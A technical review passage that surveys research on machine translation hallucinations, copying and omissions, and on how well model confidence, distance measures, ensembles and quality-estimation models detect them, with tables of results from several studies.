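Confidence can also mislead when the input is in the right language. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained an English–French transformer on data from a news translation competition and tested it on other kinds of text. As a detector of unfamiliar text, confidence scored 34% on IT documents, 36% on both medical text and film and television subtitles, and 66% on translations of the Koran.

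These low scores are less worrying than those for copies, because a short, formulaic line from a software manual may be unfamiliar but still easy to translate. But they show that confidence measures how predictable the output is and is a poor guide to how familiar the input is.

Ren and colleagues improved on the plain distance by subtracting the sentence's distance from a broad sample of web text. This relative distance measures whether a sentence is closer to the training data or to the web in general, so a sentence far from both no longer looks suspicious just for being unusual. On the source sentences, it scored 96% for IT documents, 97% for subtitles and 84% for medical text, but only 39% for legal text. Ren and colleagues found that the legal text shared more of its words with the training data than any other test set did, so it may not have been very unfamiliar. They did not test foreign-language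 input.

The distance also depends on a good estimate of Σ, which Ren and colleagues computed from 100,000 training examples. With few examples, the standard estimate is poor. In dialogue systems, which sort requests by what the user wants, *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that more robust estimates consistently beat the standard one. A translation developer has millions of training sentences and is unlikely to face this problem, except when adapting a system to a small specialist collection.

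### What it costs to run several models

An ensemble multiplies the cost of both training and translation. Vazhentsev and colleagues timed the methods on the same English–German test:

| Method | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| One model, confidence only | 834 |
| Distance from the training data, in addition to translation | 152 |
| Repeated runs with dropout (BLEUVar) | 4,110 |
| Ensemble of five models | 9,533 |

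The ensemble took more than eleven times as long as a single model, while the distance measure added 18%. Ensembles also translate slightly better, which partly makes up for the extra time. In Malinin and Gales's experiments, ten models raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.1 for English–German, and four to six would have given most of that gain.

Malinin and Gales also built an ensemble from ten saved states of a single training run, one from each of the last ten passes through the data. This takes less training than ten separate models, though translation still requires running all ten saved states. With reverse mutual information, the ensemble scored 73.2% on French input to the English–German models and 82.3% on German input, about six or seven points lower than ten separately trained models.

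A single model can also learn to imitate an ensemble. Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, trained a transformer to predict the range of scores that the ensemble members would give each token. Drawing random scores from that range replaces running each member. The transformer matched the ensemble's translation quality and beat it at detecting unfamiliar input by up to about ten points of ROC-AUC.

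The fastest method skips translation. In *Who Needs Decoders?*, Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues (2023) attached a small network to the encoder and trained it to predict how uncertain an ensemble would be about the sentence. The small network processed a test set in 17.9 seconds. One large model took 827 seconds to translate the same set with a beam width of 12, so running three such models in a row would take about 138 times as long as the small network.

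This network learned from the ensemble's uncertainty about human translations rather than about the ensemble's own output. Copies should therefore be less likely to mislead it, since they don't enter the calculation. But the tests covered only English text, drawn from news, medical writing, Reddit comments and encyclopedia articles, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds when an English–German system is given a French sentence.

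## Experiments that make translators invent text

The translators in the foreign-language tests tended to copy their input word for word, whereas a hallucination keeps almost nothing from the source. Researchers can provoke hallucinations by disturbing the input, planting mismatched pairs in the training data, or switching to an unfamiliar kind of text. None of these methods needs identical pairs.

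### One inserted token

The name "hallucination" comes from a Google team. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small change to the input can make a translator write something unrelated to it. Later papers cite this work under the name of co-author Katherine Lee.

*Hallucination*, an online summary of the research, describes how researchers took German sentences that a small recurrent network translated acceptably into English, inserted one extra token and translated them again. They tried 100 very common tokens, 100 rare ones, 100 in between and punctuation marks, in four positions. They compared the two translations using a variant of BLEU that counts only shared words and word pairs, and recorded a hallucination if the score was 0.01 or less, which means almost no words in common. The insertions caused hallucinations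 in 73% of the test sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. For a tiny two-layer transformer, the average was 15%.

These rates sound worse than they are. The team could disturb each sentence in more than 1,200 ways, and the 73% seems to include every sentence for which at least one of them caused a hallucination. The team also counted output that stayed largely in German or skipped to the end of the sentence, which are untranslated output and omission rather than invented text.

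The best remedy was to add a disturbed version of every training sentence, which doubled the training data. It helped mainly against the token types and positions included in training. The team also found warning signs in the attention weights and the decoder's stability, but they do not list the model's probability for the invented text as one.

Later models are much harder to push into hallucinating by altering their input. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) altered 50,000 English sentences from the training data of an English–Chinese transformer and used a rule to exclude outputs that copied the source. They got 1,307 hallucinations by inserting a token at the start, 623 by deleting letters and 270 by capitalising words. In one case, deleting a few letters made the model translate a passage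 about Republicans living abroad as a notice about the right of forum administrators to delete comments.

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, ran a similar test on translation from English into 31 languages. They used three M2M-100 models, which cover 100 languages, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The average hallucination rate stayed below 0.3% in every group of languages. None of the models hallucinated in the five languages with the most training data. The test covered only the fifth of eligible sentences that the models had translated best, so it gives little evidence about difficult text. It also compared only the finished translations, not their probabilities.

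Language models can fail this way too. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) disturbed English sentences before translation into Czech and Ukrainian. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA further trained to follow instructions, hallucinated less often than LLaMA itself, and combining several candidate translations lowered the rate further.

These experiments show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it happens. Guerreiro and colleagues, who studied hallucinations on clean, familiar input in 2022, object that artificial settings amplify the problem.

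### Memorised sentences

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that the fragile sentences are the ones a model has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten transformers, each on a random 101,000 of the same 160,000 German–English pairs. For any given pair, about six of the models had seen it in training and four had not:

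memorisation value = average score of models trained with the pair − average score of models trained without it

The score is chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the target in the data. If models trained on a pair average 0.95 and models not trained on it average 0.30, the pair's memorisation value is the difference, 0.65, and the models can produce that translation only because they were trained on it. One pair with a value of 0.94 was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

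Raunak and colleagues took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones from the rest of the training data, and put each of 30 common tokens in front of each sentence. They repeated the comparison with two other scores for measuring memorisation:

| Score used to measure memorisation | Memorised sentences that led to hallucinations, of 100 | Random sentences, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 |
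| BLEU | 42 | 2 |
| Exact match with the target | 8 | 4 |

With chrF as the score, the memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations in at most 3,000 attempts, and the random ones produced one. The gap nearly disappears when the score is exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly perfect translation. The result also covers only the most memorised 0.06% of the training data. Many of the examples that Raunak and colleagues print are odd in other ways (some are chants or strings of numbers), so memorisation may not be the only reason they are fragile.

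A plausible explanation is that the model recalls a memorised translation from a few cues in the source, and a new token disrupts those cues. Consistent with this, the models' attention concentrated on fewer source tokens for memorised sentences than for random ones. Raunak and colleagues did not report what probability the models gave to the invented text.

They inserted the token at the start because they considered that position the most reliable trigger in the Google experiments. The online summary contradicts itself on this point, but a later test supports their view. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) put an unknown-word token into 200 well-translated Romanian sentences and found that it did less damage the later it appeared in the sentence. A common Romanian word in the same positions was less likely to cause hallucinations.

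Memorisation doesn't mainly affect the worst training pairs. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) measured memorisation for five million pairs in five languages, using the probability of the target instead of its overlap with the output. Even after 100 passes through the data, the models gave low probability to targets barely related to their sources. In one example from the list published by Raunak and colleagues, the German for "and we had no idea where he was" is paired with "it looks like the technological problem is solved", and the pair's memorisation value is only 0.08.

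The models instead memorised pairs with subtler faults, often a missing word or phrase, such as "We need a viable suspect" with a German target that means "We need a suspect". In a sample that Dankers and colleagues labelled by hand, targets that left something out were easier to memorise than targets that added something. Deleting all highly memorised pairs would be a poor remedy, though, because they contribute more to translation quality than other pairs do.

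### Four kinds of mismatched pairs

A model can learn to ignore the source without memorising any particular bad pair. To test how, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 normal ones, making about 12% of the training data wrong. The mismatched pairs came in four kinds, depending on whether the sources, the targets, both or neither were repeated. Repeated sources or targets consisted of 21 sentences that each occurred 1,000 times.

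The researchers then checked the translations of 21 test sentences by hand. Two kinds of training noise repeated these sentences as sources. The models trained with the other kinds had not seen them before.

| Added sources | Added targets | German–English: faulty outputs, of 21 | English–German: faulty outputs, of 21 | BLEU on the ordinary test, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 33.7 |
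| Unique | Unique | 7 detached | 3 detached | 33.8 |
| Unique | Repeated | 8 detached, 1 repetitive | 2 detached | 33.3 |
| Repeated | Unique | 16 repetitive | 10 repetitive | 34.0 |
| Repeated | Repeated | 21 with the wrong target from training | 21 with the wrong target from training | 33.9 |

When the training data paired many different sources with the same few targets, the model sometimes returned one of those targets word for word. All ten detached outputs in that row are exact copies of a training target. Given a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future, the model wrote that a football player had never experienced a victory like this.

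When the training data paired the same source with 1,000 different targets, the output became repetitive. The model translated the German sentence about the unpleasant situation as a remark about the US that uses the phrase "has been in the past" twice. Raunak and colleagues suggest that such data makes the decoder unstable. Another possible explanation is that the model gains little from predicting any particular target, so it falls back on phrases that are common in any English text.

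The ordinary test score barely moved in any of these cases. Copies did far more damage in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments, partly because of a difference in set-up. Here, the mismatched pairs mostly came from a different corpus from the ordinary training and test data, so the damage could stay confined to text that resembled the bad pairs. On the 21 sentences, BLEU against correct translations fell from 20.6 to about 13 with unique sources and to below 1 with repeated ones.

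### Training data written by a model

Developers often train one translation model on the output of another. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary text in the target language into the source language, and its translations become the source side of new training pairs. In distillation, a teacher model translates the source side of the training data, and a student model, usually smaller, learns from those translations instead of the human ones.

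Raunak and colleagues used their noisy models for both jobs and counted suspected hallucinations automatically. They looked only at the 1% of pairs with the lowest LASER similarity, and counted an output if it was repetitive or was also the translation of a different sentence. This count can't include copies, because LASER gives them the highest possible similarity.

| Noise in the training of the translating model | Distillation, of about 160,000 | Back-translation, of 1,000,000 |
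|---|---|---|
| (Human translations, for comparison) | 41 | – |
| None | 120 | – |
| Unique sources, unique targets | 119 | 5,009 |
| Unique sources, repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources, unique targets | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | 136 | 12 |

Distillation tripled the count even without added noise, and repeated targets raised it almost seventeenfold. The back-translation results include no figure from a clean model, so the table shows only which kinds of noise do the most harm. The back-translation count could not exceed 10,000, and two of the figures are so close to that limit that they are underestimates. Without the similarity condition, the model trained on repeated targets produced 176,184 outputs that also appeared as the translation of some other sentence.

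Raunak and colleagues did not report the model's probabilities, but that number allows a rough estimate. They created the back-translations by random sampling, which draws outputs in proportion to their probability. If the sampling was unrestricted and nearly all the repeated outputs were the 21 planted sentences, those sentences had about 18% of the model's probability on average, or 0.8% each. For a 20-token output, that is an average token probability of 0.79, the same as for the copy in the earlier worked example, which could beat a correct translation. A memorised hallucination might therefore pass a confidence check just as easily.

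The repeated outputs could also cause a different fault in a model trained on the back-translated data. Each planted German sentence would be a source paired with thousands of unrelated English targets, the pattern that led to repetitive output. Raunak and colleagues left training on such data to future work.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained student models in five translation directions, with 12 to 48 million pairs and no added noise. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained on the original data. On average, the students produced 31% more repetitive hallucinations and 13.8% more detached ones, although repetitive hallucinations did not increase for Polish–English. The absolute rates are low. For English–German, suspected detached hallucinations rose from 0.56%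 to 0.65% of outputs and repetitive ones from 0.014% to 0.021%.

The students still translated better overall and produced fewer detached hallucinations than their teachers. This helps reconcile the result with the multilingual test by Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, in which SMaLL100 hallucinated less than its teacher, the largest M2M-100 model, in languages with little or moderate training data. That comparison did not include an equally small model trained without a teacher, and SMaLL100 also differed from its teacher in design and mix of languages.

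When the teachers translated with beam search instead of the original greedy decoding, the students produced less repetitive output than the comparison model, but still more detached hallucinations. Dankers and Raunak also briefly trained each teacher on 500,000 pairs whose targets it could almost reproduce and in which it was highly confident. This reduced the students' repetitive hallucinations by 59% with almost no change in BLEU, whereas training on random pairs did not help.

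Like dual cross-entropy filtering, this selection would keep identical pairs if the teacher had learned to copy. Dankers and Raunak did not report how confident the models were in their hallucinations, but they found that students rarely reproduced the translations the teacher was least confident in.

### Text from a new domain

Hallucinations are most common when a translator is given a kind of text, or domain, that was missing from its training data. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English transformer and a phrase-based system on 1.1 million pairs of medical text. They tested both on IT documents, laws, the Koran and subtitles. One of the researchers judged 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. An output counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but inadequate as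 a translation.

| | Medical text | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2% | 35% |
| Phrase-based system | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference translations | 2% | 2% |

The transformer turned "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") into a statement about pharmacokinetics in patients with renal impairment. In a sentence about Turkish and Chinese production, "Chinese" led it to produce "Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a standard term in drug manufacturing. The phrase-based system's output was more faithful but less fluent. The two systems had almost the same BLEU score on the new domains, 11.7 and 11.8, so the score did not reflect the large difference in how they failed.

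Unfamiliar words don't fully explain the problem. About 20% of the words in the IT documents were new to the systems, a slightly higher share than in the Koran, yet the transformer scored 17.1 BLEU on the IT documents and 1.1 on the Koran.

The most successful remedy reduced hallucinations to 29% by training the model to reconstruct the source from its own translation, which discourages output that ignores the source. Distillation into a student of the same size gave 33%, so there was no sign that it amplified hallucination, but with 400 judged sentences a two-point difference could easily be chance. Müller and colleagues did not report the probability of the hallucinated text.

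### Exposure bias

Ordinary training always gives the decoder a correct prefix, so the decoder never learns to recover from its own errors. Researchers call this gap between training and use exposure bias. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) used the same medical training data to test whether exposure bias causes the hallucinations in new domains.

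They took models with ordinary training and trained them further with a method that avoids the gap, minimum risk training. The model samples four translations of each source sentence, and training minimises their expected error:

risk = Σ P(sample) × (1 − BLEU of the sample)

The sum covers the four samples, whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and BLEU ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two samples, a hallucination with probability 0.6 and BLEU 0, and a rough translation with probability 0.4 and BLEU 0.5. The risk is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Reducing the hallucination's probability to 0.2 raises the rough translation's to 0.8 and lowers the risk to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Training therefore uses whole sentences that the model generated, including any errors in them.

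Two German speakers helped count the hallucinations in the new domains, at three beam widths:

| Training | Beam width 1 | Beam width 4 | Beam width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Ordinary, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Minimum risk training helped in every setting, but most of the hallucinations remained. Wang and Sennrich therefore attribute them only partly to exposure bias. Exposure bias may explain even less than they suggest, because the method also rewards BLEU directly, which could itself improve the output. On medical text, where models with ordinary training hallucinated only 1% to 2% of the time, minimum risk training did not consistently improve BLEU.

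A wider beam increased hallucinations here, just as it increases copying, but in the Google experiments beam search reduced hallucinations. Wang and Sennrich's probability measurements suggest a reason. They computed the average token probability at each position for correct translations and for "distractors", random medical sentences of the same length. On medical text, correct translations started with much higher probability than distractors, so an unrelated sentence would rarely survive in the beam. In new domains this initial advantage was smaller, and after the first few tokens the models gave distractors about as much probability as correct translations, or possibly more.

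Wang and Sennrich measured the probability of unrelated text, but not of the hallucinations their models produced. Those should usually be more probable than random sentences, because beam search selects for probability. A confidence check could therefore have trouble separating hallucinations from correct translations in a new domain. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two, which should make such a check more useful.

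The comparison with random sentences may also mislead researchers about the cause. If a model hallucinates because it relies too heavily on its previous output, the source should have less influence on what it writes next. Xu and colleagues measured this influence with a technique that divides the credit for each predicted token between the source and the previous output. Earlier work had found that the source had less influence when researchers forced a model to continue from random text. But in real hallucinations caused by disturbed input, the source had slightly more influence than in normal translations.

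In the hallucinated translations, much of the source's influence came from a few tokens that stayed the same from one step to the next, whereas a normal translation moves through the sentence. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) also links hallucinations to how the model handles the source, specifically to poor encoder embeddings and vulnerable attention between decoder and encoder. Xu and colleagues examined source influence in disturbed sentences rather than new domains, so exposure bias may still contribute to hallucinations in new domains.

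## Human annotation of natural errors: where confidence works

In a 2022 study, Guerreiro and colleagues examined hallucinations that nobody had provoked. An ordinary German–English model translated clean, familiar text, and professional translators judged the outputs that looked suspicious. Of the checks that need no reference translation, the model's own confidence was the best at finding hallucinations. By contrast, Malinin and Gales had earlier found that their models were usually more confident on foreign-language input than on normal sentences.

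### From 1.3 million translations to 294 hallucinations

The data consisted of 5.8 million sentence pairs from the 2018 news translation competition, excluding ParaCrawl. The researchers filtered it by language and length and trained a standard transformer with 77 million parameters on two thirds of the pairs. They kept the rest for testing and removed every pair that scored below 0.5 on Bicleaner, a tool that scores how well the two sides of a pair match. This left about 1.3 million test pairs.

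Hallucinations are so rare in this setting that reading outputs at random would have been hopeless. At a rate of 0.2%, the lowest in earlier work, 3,415 random outputs would contain about seven. The researchers therefore let ten detection methods choose what the translators would read:

- the model's confidence
- the similarity between the output and ten further translations made with dropout switched on
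- two rules based on attention
- a count of repeated phrases
- a search for identical translations of different sentences
- a network trained to spot replaced words
- COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model
- chrF and COMET, which compare the output with a reference translation

From each method they took the 250 worst-scoring outputs and another 250 from the worst 5,000 or so. After overlaps, 3,415 outputs remained.

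After a qualifying test and three hours of training, two translators marked each output as correct or incorrect and answered yes-or-no questions about the incorrect ones. Both judged the same 400 outputs to measure their agreement, which was scored so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed closely on full detachment (0.89) and repetition (0.86), but much less on strong detachment (0.45), where part of the output still relates to the source.

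Annotators found 2,048 outputs correct (60%) and 1,073 with ordinary errors (31%). The remaining 294 (9%) were hallucinations: 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 repetitive. All the outputs were selected by methods meant to find bad translations, so the 9% isn't an overall hallucination rate.

### How the detectors compared

Guerreiro and colleagues allowed each method to flag only about 0.4% of the 1.3 million outputs and compared how many of the hallucinations each one caught. Confidence did about as well as COMET, even though COMET also used a human translation. In a random sample of 200 judged outputs that confidence had flagged, 33% were correct translations.

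COMET-QE, then a leading quality-estimation model, found fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET. Keeping only the hallucinations that both confidence and COMET-QE flagged would have lost nearly 80% of those confidence found. Yet COMET-QE was as good as COMET at finding ordinary errors. It could detect bad translations but not measure how bad they were, probably because its training data contained few terrible translations.

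Several methods designed for hallucinations also did poorly. The repeated-phrase count found only 32 of the 86 repetitive outputs, though it raised no false alarms. The search for identical translations flagged 10 hallucinations and 37 other outputs. Only two of the 1.3 million outputs had a chrF score below 1%, which earlier studies had treated as a sign of hallucination. One of the attention rules flags translations in which the decoder attends mostly to the end-of-sentence token, and nearly all the translations it flagged were correct.

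In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) used the same judgements to calculate a ROC-AUC for each type of hallucination. They also tested CometKiwi, a newer quality-estimation model whose training data did include hallucinations.

| Type | Number | Confidence, ROC-AUC | Confidence, false alarms when it catches 90% | CometKiwi, ROC-AUC |
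|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 95.6 | 4.6% | 87.8 |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 80.2 | 65.4% | 81.8 |
| Repetitive | 86 | 71.1 | 73.0% | 93.0 |
| All | 294 | 83.4 | 59.0% | 87.0 |

Confidence is excellent at finding fully detached hallucinations but mediocre at finding other kinds. Using it to catch 90% of all hallucinations would also mean flagging 59% of the other outputs, or about 1,840 false alarms for 265 hallucinations. CometKiwi outperformed confidence overall within the same year, so the 2022 result doesn't show that confidence beats quality estimation in general.

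Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) rescored the same outputs in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* and got similar results for confidence, 83.0% overall and 93.5% for full detachment. COMET-QE scored 70.2% and 66.1%, so it did worst on the most obvious failures. They count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 ordinary errors, which suggests they moved 29 outputs from one class to the other. They also found that strongly detached outputs fall into two groups, one with confidence typical of full hallucinations and the other with confidence typical of ordinary errors. They leave the reason open.

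Many of the correct translations were in the pool only because the model had little confidence in them, which makes the test harder than everyday use. But a hallucination that none of the ten methods flagged would never have reached the translators. The 95.6% is also based on less evidence than it seems, because the 118 fully detached outputs contain only 44 different sentences. For example, "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appeared as the translation of several unrelated sources.

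Most of those repeated sentences do not seem to have been memorised whole, since only 4 of the 44 exactly match a target in the training data. The others contain long stretches that occur there often. This may be why the model was unsure of them. A model trained on thousands of copies of one wrong target could be far more confident in it.

### Where copies and omissions went

The translators had no label for copies or untranslated output. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues report that some copies ended up among the fully detached hallucinations, and they suggest catching copies with a simple comparison of the source and the output.

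Few of the 118 fully detached outputs can have been exact copies. LaBSE, a sentence-embedding model, scored 98.9% on these outputs. Like LASER, it would rate an exact copy as safer than almost anything else, so each copy would lower its score by about 0.85 percentage points. Its score was only 1.1 points below perfect, which leaves room for one exact copy. We can therefore learn almost nothing about copying from the high score for confidence.

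Data preparation helps explain why copies were so rare. The language filter rejects exact copies, so the model had few examples to learn from. Bicleaner should also have removed test pairs whose reference copied the source, such as menus, which are the kind of text a model is most likely to leave untranslated. Of the ten selection methods, only COMET and chrF could obviously be expected to flag a confident copy. The study does not report how many of the 1.3 million outputs were copies.

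Omissions counted as ordinary errors, which researchers group with good translations when they score hallucination detection. A model's confidence therefore scores better as a hallucination detector when it is very high for a shortened translation. The best method by far for detecting omissions was an attention rule that counts how many source words received little of the decoder's attention.

Other researchers defined hallucination differently. The Google team included untranslated and shortened output, while Raunak and colleagues excluded copies and short outputs. Xu and colleagues also used a rule to remove copies. A figure for "hallucination detection" may therefore cover copying and omission, only one of them, or neither.

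### Wider checks

The German–English study covers one small model and one language pair. Three later studies go further. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professionals mark hallucinations and omissions in many languages. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) used automatic detectors to examine large multilingual models. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) tested several detectors on Sinhala–English.

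| Languages | Size | Source of the labels | Confidence on hallucinations, ROC-AUC | Confidence on omissions, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, 2022 | 3,415 outputs | Professional translators | 83 | Not reported |
| 18 directions, 2023 | 2,865 outputs | Professional translators | 79 | 56 |
| Over 100 directions, 2023 | Over a million translations | Automatic detectors | Not tested | Not tested |
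| Sinhala–English, 2026 | 3,017 test pairs | Artificial errors | 88 | No labels |

Only the first two rows measure confidence on natural errors that people have judged.

### HalOmi

The outputs in HalOmi came from the smallest NLLB model, with 600 million parameters. They cover translation in both directions between English and each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian, Spanish, Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and between Spanish and Yoruba. *OTTAWA* (2024), which reuses the data, reports 2,865 outputs in total. Each direction has fewer than 200 outputs, so results for a single direction are imprecise.

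As in the German–English study, existing detectors, including confidence, had rated most of the outputs as suspicious, but this time some came from a uniform random sample. For the better-resourced languages and for translation out of English, Dale and colleagues also added noisier source sentences, taken from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, to draw out more errors.

One translator annotated each language and a second reviewed the work. Both had to score 96% on a qualifying test. They marked individual words and graded each output by whether the errors affected one or two words, at least three words, or nearly the whole sentence. The score in the table is the share of output pairs that a detector ranks in the right order, counting only pairs with different grades. With only two grades, it would be the ordinary ROC-AUC.

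Confidence scored 79% on hallucinations, compared with 78% for LaBSE and 75% for COMET-QE. Dale and colleagues call confidence the most stable of these methods across translation directions. Several newer detectors had beaten it on the German–English data, but they didn't on other languages. BLASER, a newer quality-estimation model, matched the best methods on the well-resourced languages and beat them on the others.

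On omissions, confidence scored 56%, barely better than guessing. Dale and colleagues measured this only on outputs without hallucinations, so that the more serious failures wouldn't drive the result. The weak score is what the product formula predicts, because it has no factor for missing words. Some of the English–Spanish examples they print show the problem:

| English source | Spanish output | Translators' verdict | Average log-probability |
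|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences about the discovery of a tomb | Second sentence missing | Omission | −0.66 |
| A remark about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | Complete translation | Correct | −0.74 |
| :Oh | ¿Por qué no lo haces? ("Why don't you do it?") | Hallucination | −2.18 |
| Kemet. | Kemet. | Correct | −2.76 |

The model was more confident in a translation that dropped a whole sentence than in a complete and correct one. It had very little confidence in "Kemet.", a correctly copied ancient name for Egypt, so a threshold that catches the hallucination would also flag this output. The first step of a copy is improbable, and it makes up almost all of a one-word copy. In a long copy, many easily predicted tokens can offset it.

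HalOmi's definition is also strict in places, since it counts a word as hallucinated if nothing in the source corresponds to it. The annotators therefore marked "de Representantes" in a translation of "Speaker of the House", although the Spanish phrase only specifies which House is meant. Confidence scores did not flag this addition, but few readers would mind it.

The translation settings may have improved the results for confidence. Dale and colleagues prevented the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens, which rules out most of the loops that confidence detected poorly in the German–English data. They also discarded garbled or wrong-language output before scoring, on the grounds that a reader can recognise it without seeing the source. That is reasonable for a study of misleading translations, but it means HalOmi cannot be used to test how well confidence detects untranslated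 output either.

For comparison, Dale and colleagues produced artificial hallucinations by weakening the connection between encoder and decoder to 0.3 of its normal strength. On these, confidence scored 72%, while a method that measures how much the output depends on the source scored 83%. On natural hallucinations, confidence scored 79% and the other method 74%. The ranking also reversed when the natural and artificial examples had the same mix of error types, although confidence then led by only four points on the natural ones. A detector that does well on artificial hallucinations may therefore be a poor choice for ordinary use.

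### Large multilingual models

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues studied far more text but did not test confidence. They used three M2M-100 models and the smaller SMaLL100 to translate encyclopedia and medical sentences. Their main detector flags an output if the source contributed unusually little to it, and a second flags repeated phrases. Human judgements had supported both methods on the German–English data, but nobody checked the new results by hand.

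The study does show how much hallucination depends on the language. These are the average rates for translation into and out of English:

| Model | Languages with little training data | Medium | Much |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion parameters | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million parameters | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

A few very bad languages raise the averages in the first column. For the smallest M2M-100 model, the median there is only 2.9%.

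The models did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text than on encyclopedia text, unlike the models trained on a single domain in earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that few kinds of text were unfamiliar to models trained on 7.5 billion pairs from the web. They also traced some abusive hallucinations to exact matches in the web data. In Tamil, more than one hallucination in eight contained abusive language, and different models produced the same sentences. These could be an exception to the finding that natural hallucinations are rarely exact copies of training targets. It would be useful to know how confident the models were in them.

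The method is also unlikely to count copies. To avoid false alarms, the researchers discarded candidates with very high LaBSE similarity to the source, which exact copies always have. Copies also depend heavily on the source, so the main detector should not flag them. The same detectors found more than 85% of hallucinations caused by disturbed input, but those they missed included source copies and output in the wrong language.

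### Sinhala–English

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke had no annotated hallucinations for Sinhala, so they made their own. They took 7,500 English reference translations and introduced errors in five ways: swapping names, changing numbers, inserting antonyms, exchanging subject and object, and having a model rewrite the sentence at random. They drew a balanced test set of 3,017 examples from the resulting corpus of 45,000.

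Confidence scored 88.0% at telling damaged references from intact ones. A detector trained on the same kinds of damage scored 97.2%, and a combination tuned on separate data gave confidence zero weight. The study did not label missing words, so it has no result for omissions.

The 88% is a weak guide to real errors. The researchers used an NLLB model to score text it had not written, and it is likely to give a sentence containing a random name a low probability. A real hallucination is text the model selected during its own search. Their confidence score is also the total log-probability, not divided by length, so it penalises long sentences.

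Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran eight translation systems on 1,485 real sentences and counted how many outputs the trained detector flagged. The count ranged from 51 for the smaller NLLB model to 433 for OPUS-MT. Of the 51 flagged NLLB outputs, 28 were among the 30% in which the model had the least confidence, when chance would predict about 15. Across the eight systems, the share of flagged outputs that fell in this least confident 30% ranged from 55% to 67%. These counts suggest that the models have low confidence in most flagged outputs, although Obeysekara and Jayatilleke conclude that the strong systems are confident about most of theirs.

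Sentence length may explain part of this apparently encouraging result. A longer output has a lower total log-probability and more words that could trigger the detector. It is also unclear how many flagged sentences were wrong, because there are no human judgements and the detector often flags harmless synonyms, such as "said" for "stated".

### Why confidence fails on foreign input but finds hallucinations

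The studies on natural errors differ from the tests on foreign input in several ways, but not all of the differences matter equally.

Familiar input is not the main reason confidence works here. HalOmi included noisy discussion comments, and confidence still scored 79%. Confidence also detected scrambled English well in Malinin and Gales's experiments, and their tests with fixed outputs showed that confidence is misleading on foreign input mainly because the model copies it.

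Clean training data affects how often a model copies. The German–English model was trained on text that had passed a language filter. Malinin and Gales's English–German training set is probably the 2014 competition data, since the two are the same size. Ott and colleagues found that at least 1.1% of the competition data was copies, so Malinin and Gales's models were probably trained on about 50,000 examples of copying. But confidence can detect hallucinations even without clean training data, as it did in HalOmi with NLLB, which was trained partly on web text.

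Malinin and Gales compared foreign sentences with ordinary news, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues compared hallucinations with other suspicious outputs, many of which also had low confidence. This difference should make confidence work better in the foreign-input tests, so it does not explain why the results conflict.

That leaves the kind of output. The tests on foreign input were full of copies. The German–English data had hardly any, and HalOmi removed output in the wrong language. This difference seems to account for most of the clash, and it fits the way a model computes confidence. Each token's probability depends on how well the source and the preceding words determine what comes next:

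- In a long copy, the source determines almost every token after the first few, so confidence is high.
- In a shortened translation, the words that remain are good translations of their part of the source, so confidence is normal.
- In a fluent hallucination, the source offers little help in choosing the next word, so confidence is usually low.
- In a loop, the earlier repetitions make the next one easy to predict, which would explain why confidence scored only 71% on repetitive output.

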